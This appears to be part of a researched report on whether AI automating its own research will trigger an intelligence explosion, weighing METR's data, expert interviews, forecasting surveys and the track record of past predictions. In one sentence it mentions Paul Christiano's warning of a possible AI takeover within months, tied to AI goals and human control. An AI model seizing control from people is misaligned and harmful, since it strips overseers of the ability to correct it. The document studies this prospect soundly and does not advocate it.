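The best-known sceptical case came before METR's assessment. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September as a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, challenges the widespread belief in San Francisco that AI will "take off" as it gets better at improving itself. According to Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam concludes that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

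Naam's doubts about the data support this conclusion. Besides comparing benchmark projections with companies' internal data, he tried to convert Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to Epoch's public scale. The conversion matters because Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to the benchmarks in its internal index, which would make the jump look larger than it was. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than other developers, which would make such an exaggeration less likely. Neither claim has been confirmed.

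When Naam wrote, one jump at Mythos could still explain the public scores. The internal scores METR published in November are evidence against that explanation, and they also weaken the case that progress had not accelerated at all. They don't refute Naam's main conclusion. Progress at twice the old pace is still far from an intelligence explosion, and it leads to one only if the pace keeps rising.

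### One jump or a compounding loop

We can't tell from one year of doubled progress whether the pace will keep rising. If models used to gain 14 points a year and then gained 28 between October 2025 and October 2026, at least three patterns would fit those gains.

| Pattern | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 14 points, then the old pace | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| A new steady pace | 28 | 28 | 28 |
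| A pace that doubles every year | 28 | 56 | 112 |

After three years, the total gain is 56 points with a single jump, 84 at a steady pace and 196 if the pace doubles each year. Only the last pattern is a compounding loop, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

The timing of gains within the first year can help a little in distinguishing a single jump from sustained faster progress. A single jump should appear at one model, with normal progress before and after it. Anthropic's internal models don't seem to fit that pattern, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. But a steady pace and a doubling pace look much the same over a few months, especially when a company releases models at irregular intervals.

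If AI progress held steady at double its earlier pace, the loop could still be running. As Cotra's third step shows, AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the pace while ideas get harder to find. In the simple growth model, this balance occurs when r is exactly 1.

The faster the pace rises, the sooner we could detect the change. METR's interval runs from about 20% below its estimate to about 50% above. If next year's pace were 3.8 times the old one, with an interval proportionally as wide, the range would be 3.0 to 5.6, which doesn't overlap this year's. If it were only 2.4 times the old one, the range would be 1.9 to 3.5, and chance could easily explain the difference.

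To be evidence of feedback, a rising pace would also have to exceed the growth in chips and staff. Industry totals can speed up without any feedback, as Todd's revenue figures show. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total. That effect ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total. The same could happen with capabilities if a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one, or if a fast-improving method replaces an older one.

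The clearest sign of a compounding loop would be yearly gains that keep growing over several generations of models while experiment compute and staff grow no faster than before. The evidence would be more convincing if the acceleration also appeared in pretraining loss and open-ended work, because that would show it isn't limited to reinforcement learning or benchmarks.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three newer, unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower pretraining loss and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. This is more evidence that fast progress continued after METR's visit, and the drop in pretraining loss can't have come from reinforcement learning. But it is only one more model, and its results fit both a pace that doubled and then held steady and one that is still rising.

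## Forecasts and expert opinion

One year of measurements is consistent with several possible futures, so people who want a numerical estimate often turn to expert judgement. Many informed people have published forecasts, and some changed theirs sharply in November 2026. But the forecasts refer to different events, and most are about when AI will take over AI research, not how much improvement would follow.

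### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, and which milestones would be signs of one. None of their main questions called for a probability, so the study is a better guide to people's reasons than to their confidence.

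Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. But in 16 of the interviews, participants cited technical limits as a reason to doubt that growth would be explosive.

Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One company researcher said that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. The later study by Kirgis and colleagues fits the view of those two, since its agents began with reasonable hypotheses and then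 judged them badly.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Both groups' views could partly reflect where they work, so we can't tell from the split which group is right. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail, but their employers have to impress investors, and believers are more likely to join. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

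The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found participants through papers on self-improvement and through recommendations, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

### METR's forecasting pilot

METR (2025) asked for probabilities in a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight participants had experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other ten were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions.

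They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the later one.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
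|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that evidence about whether AI can outdo researchers on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. If AI could do so, the typical participant in either group put the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 at only about one in five, though some may have expected it later. The experts thought an acceleration by then more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

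The definition counts faster progress from any cause, and its baseline ends before the industry's pace nearly doubled in 2024. If Anthropic has since doubled its own pace, and benchmark points track effective compute, the company may already be improving at more than three times the 2018–2024 rate. Two years at that pace would meet the definition without further acceleration.

Because there were only 18 participants, replacing a few of them could have changed the medians noticeably. Answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

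### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its latest forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, appeared on 10 November and concerns two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
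- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In August, the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance of the second milestone arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the change, and the group supported its new dates with several calculations.

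| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

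Most of these methods depend on the same few measurements from one company, so their similar dates are not fully independent evidence. The last method keeps only runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the share is 44%, as Tadepalli's argument implies, the speedup from AI is only about 1.4.

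Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also doubts the reported uplift. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3. This probably underestimates AI's total help, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is a good reason to distrust answers given as large multiples.

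He adds that Google DeepMind's latest public models have caught up with its rivals', even though its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to those METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research were already decisive, DeepMind should have found it harder to catch up.

Other forecasts are about different events. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) defines this as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he puts the chance by 2027 at 30%,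 and his case rests mainly on benchmark trends, which are weak evidence about research judgement.

By October, Clark was saying in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". This claim is hard to score as a forecast because he names no event that could fail to happen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. The post distinguishes several kinds of forecast, including forecasts of a particular capability, of an effect on the physical world, and of the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, has warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. His warning also depends on what goals AI systems would have and how well people control them, so we can't convert it into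 a date for automated research.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Kokotajlo on a podcast in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%.

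Erdil says the difference comes from how much each believes in a software-only singularity, a loop that runs on fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data and continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. The result could be, for example, ten years of progress in six months. In terms of the growth model, they disagree about whether the returns to research (r) start above 1 and how far software can improve before r falls below 1.

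Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration will more likely than not follow. A single probability for both steps would not show how likely he thinks each one is. Suppose one person gives an 80% chance that AI automates its own research by 2029 and a 25% chance that an explosion then follows in time, while another gives 25% and 80%. Both would put the combined probability at 20%, even though the first expects automation with a fairly weak feedback loop and the second doubts automation will happen by then but expects a strong loop if it does.

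Tadepalli disagrees with the AI Futures Project about a later step. The group's model treats going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as more AI research, which the automated researchers can do. People with longer timelines often expect that step to require data from other fields, which researchers can't produce just by thinking faster. METR's report covers progress towards automated AI research, so it can't settle this disagreement, which reflects the earlier uncertainty about whether an acceleration in narrow abilities would spread to broader ones.

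In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* why they no longer wanted to rely only on METR's time horizon to predict when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system would need, and people disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises. Different assumptions about the required horizon and its growth can lead to vastly different dates.

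### How accurate past forecasts were

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Stretching the leaders' six-month predictions to between six and 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

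| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
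| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

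Some forecasts became outdated even faster. Cotra made predictions about 2026 on 14 January, and by the following month she considered those about software engineering much too conservative, as she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research were also too low, if METR's central estimate is right. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's figures imply about 1.7. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives his forecast of about a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is still unresolved.

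The more aggressive forecasters also underestimated the speedup. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasting group's December 2025 update, had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it expected less speedup from AI before full automation. Eleven months after that update, an unexpectedly large speedup of that kind led the group to move the dates earlier. Revising a forecast after new evidence is sensible, but shifts of several years in both directions show that the evidence had only weakly constrained it.

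### Why benchmark forecasts say little about the loop

A good record of forecasting benchmarks is weak evidence that someone can predict the self-improvement loop. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. Someone who assumed it would continue would have done better on nearly all of these questions, but because of one correct judgement about the trend rather than many independent ones.

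The loop's total size depends on what happens once AI does the research and the pace of progress no longer depends on how fast human effort grows. Two forecasters could have predicted every benchmark score so far correctly and still expect very different gains from full automation, because one believes r is 0.7 and the other believes it is 1.2.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. But their group estimated in November that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario overestimated measured progress but underestimated how much AI was speeding up research, so its accuracy on benchmarks didn't carry over to the strength of this feedback.

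Forecasters have underestimated AI progress most in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and this pattern may not apply to the slower or messier parts of research. Most of them correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. Adding a fixed correction to their forecasts would therefore be a mistake.

### Forecasts of how much follows

People give far more numbers for when AI will automate research than for how much improvement that would bring.

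| Forecast | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | When AI could build its successor |
| Sentinel | About 2028 | When superhuman AI arrives |
| Mowshowitz | Below 50% in 2027 | When AI can take over AI research |
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | When AI beats experts at virtually everything |
| METR's pilot | 20% and 8% before 2029 | Timing and size together |
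| Erdil and Kokotajlo | About 20% and over 50% before 2029 | Timing and size together |
| Forethought's simulation | 57% | Size, once AI has automated the research |

Only Forethought's forecast is specifically about the size of the gain. It gives the chance of at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and it comes from a simple model with guessed inputs. Lifland and colleagues address size only indirectly. They expect automated research in 2027 and put a 35–65% chance on AI that beats experts at virtually everything by the end of that year, so they think such AI could follow automated research within months. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because Lifland and colleagues relied partly on a toy model by Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's estimates.

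The thresholds differ widely even among forecasts that specify how much AI progress would accelerate. In its pilot, METR asked about progress at three times the earlier pace, while Erdil's example of ten years of progress in six months is twenty times the earlier pace. If AI progress ran at five times its earlier pace throughout 2027 and 2028, the event in METR's pilot would have happened, but the acceleration would be a quarter of that in Erdil's example.
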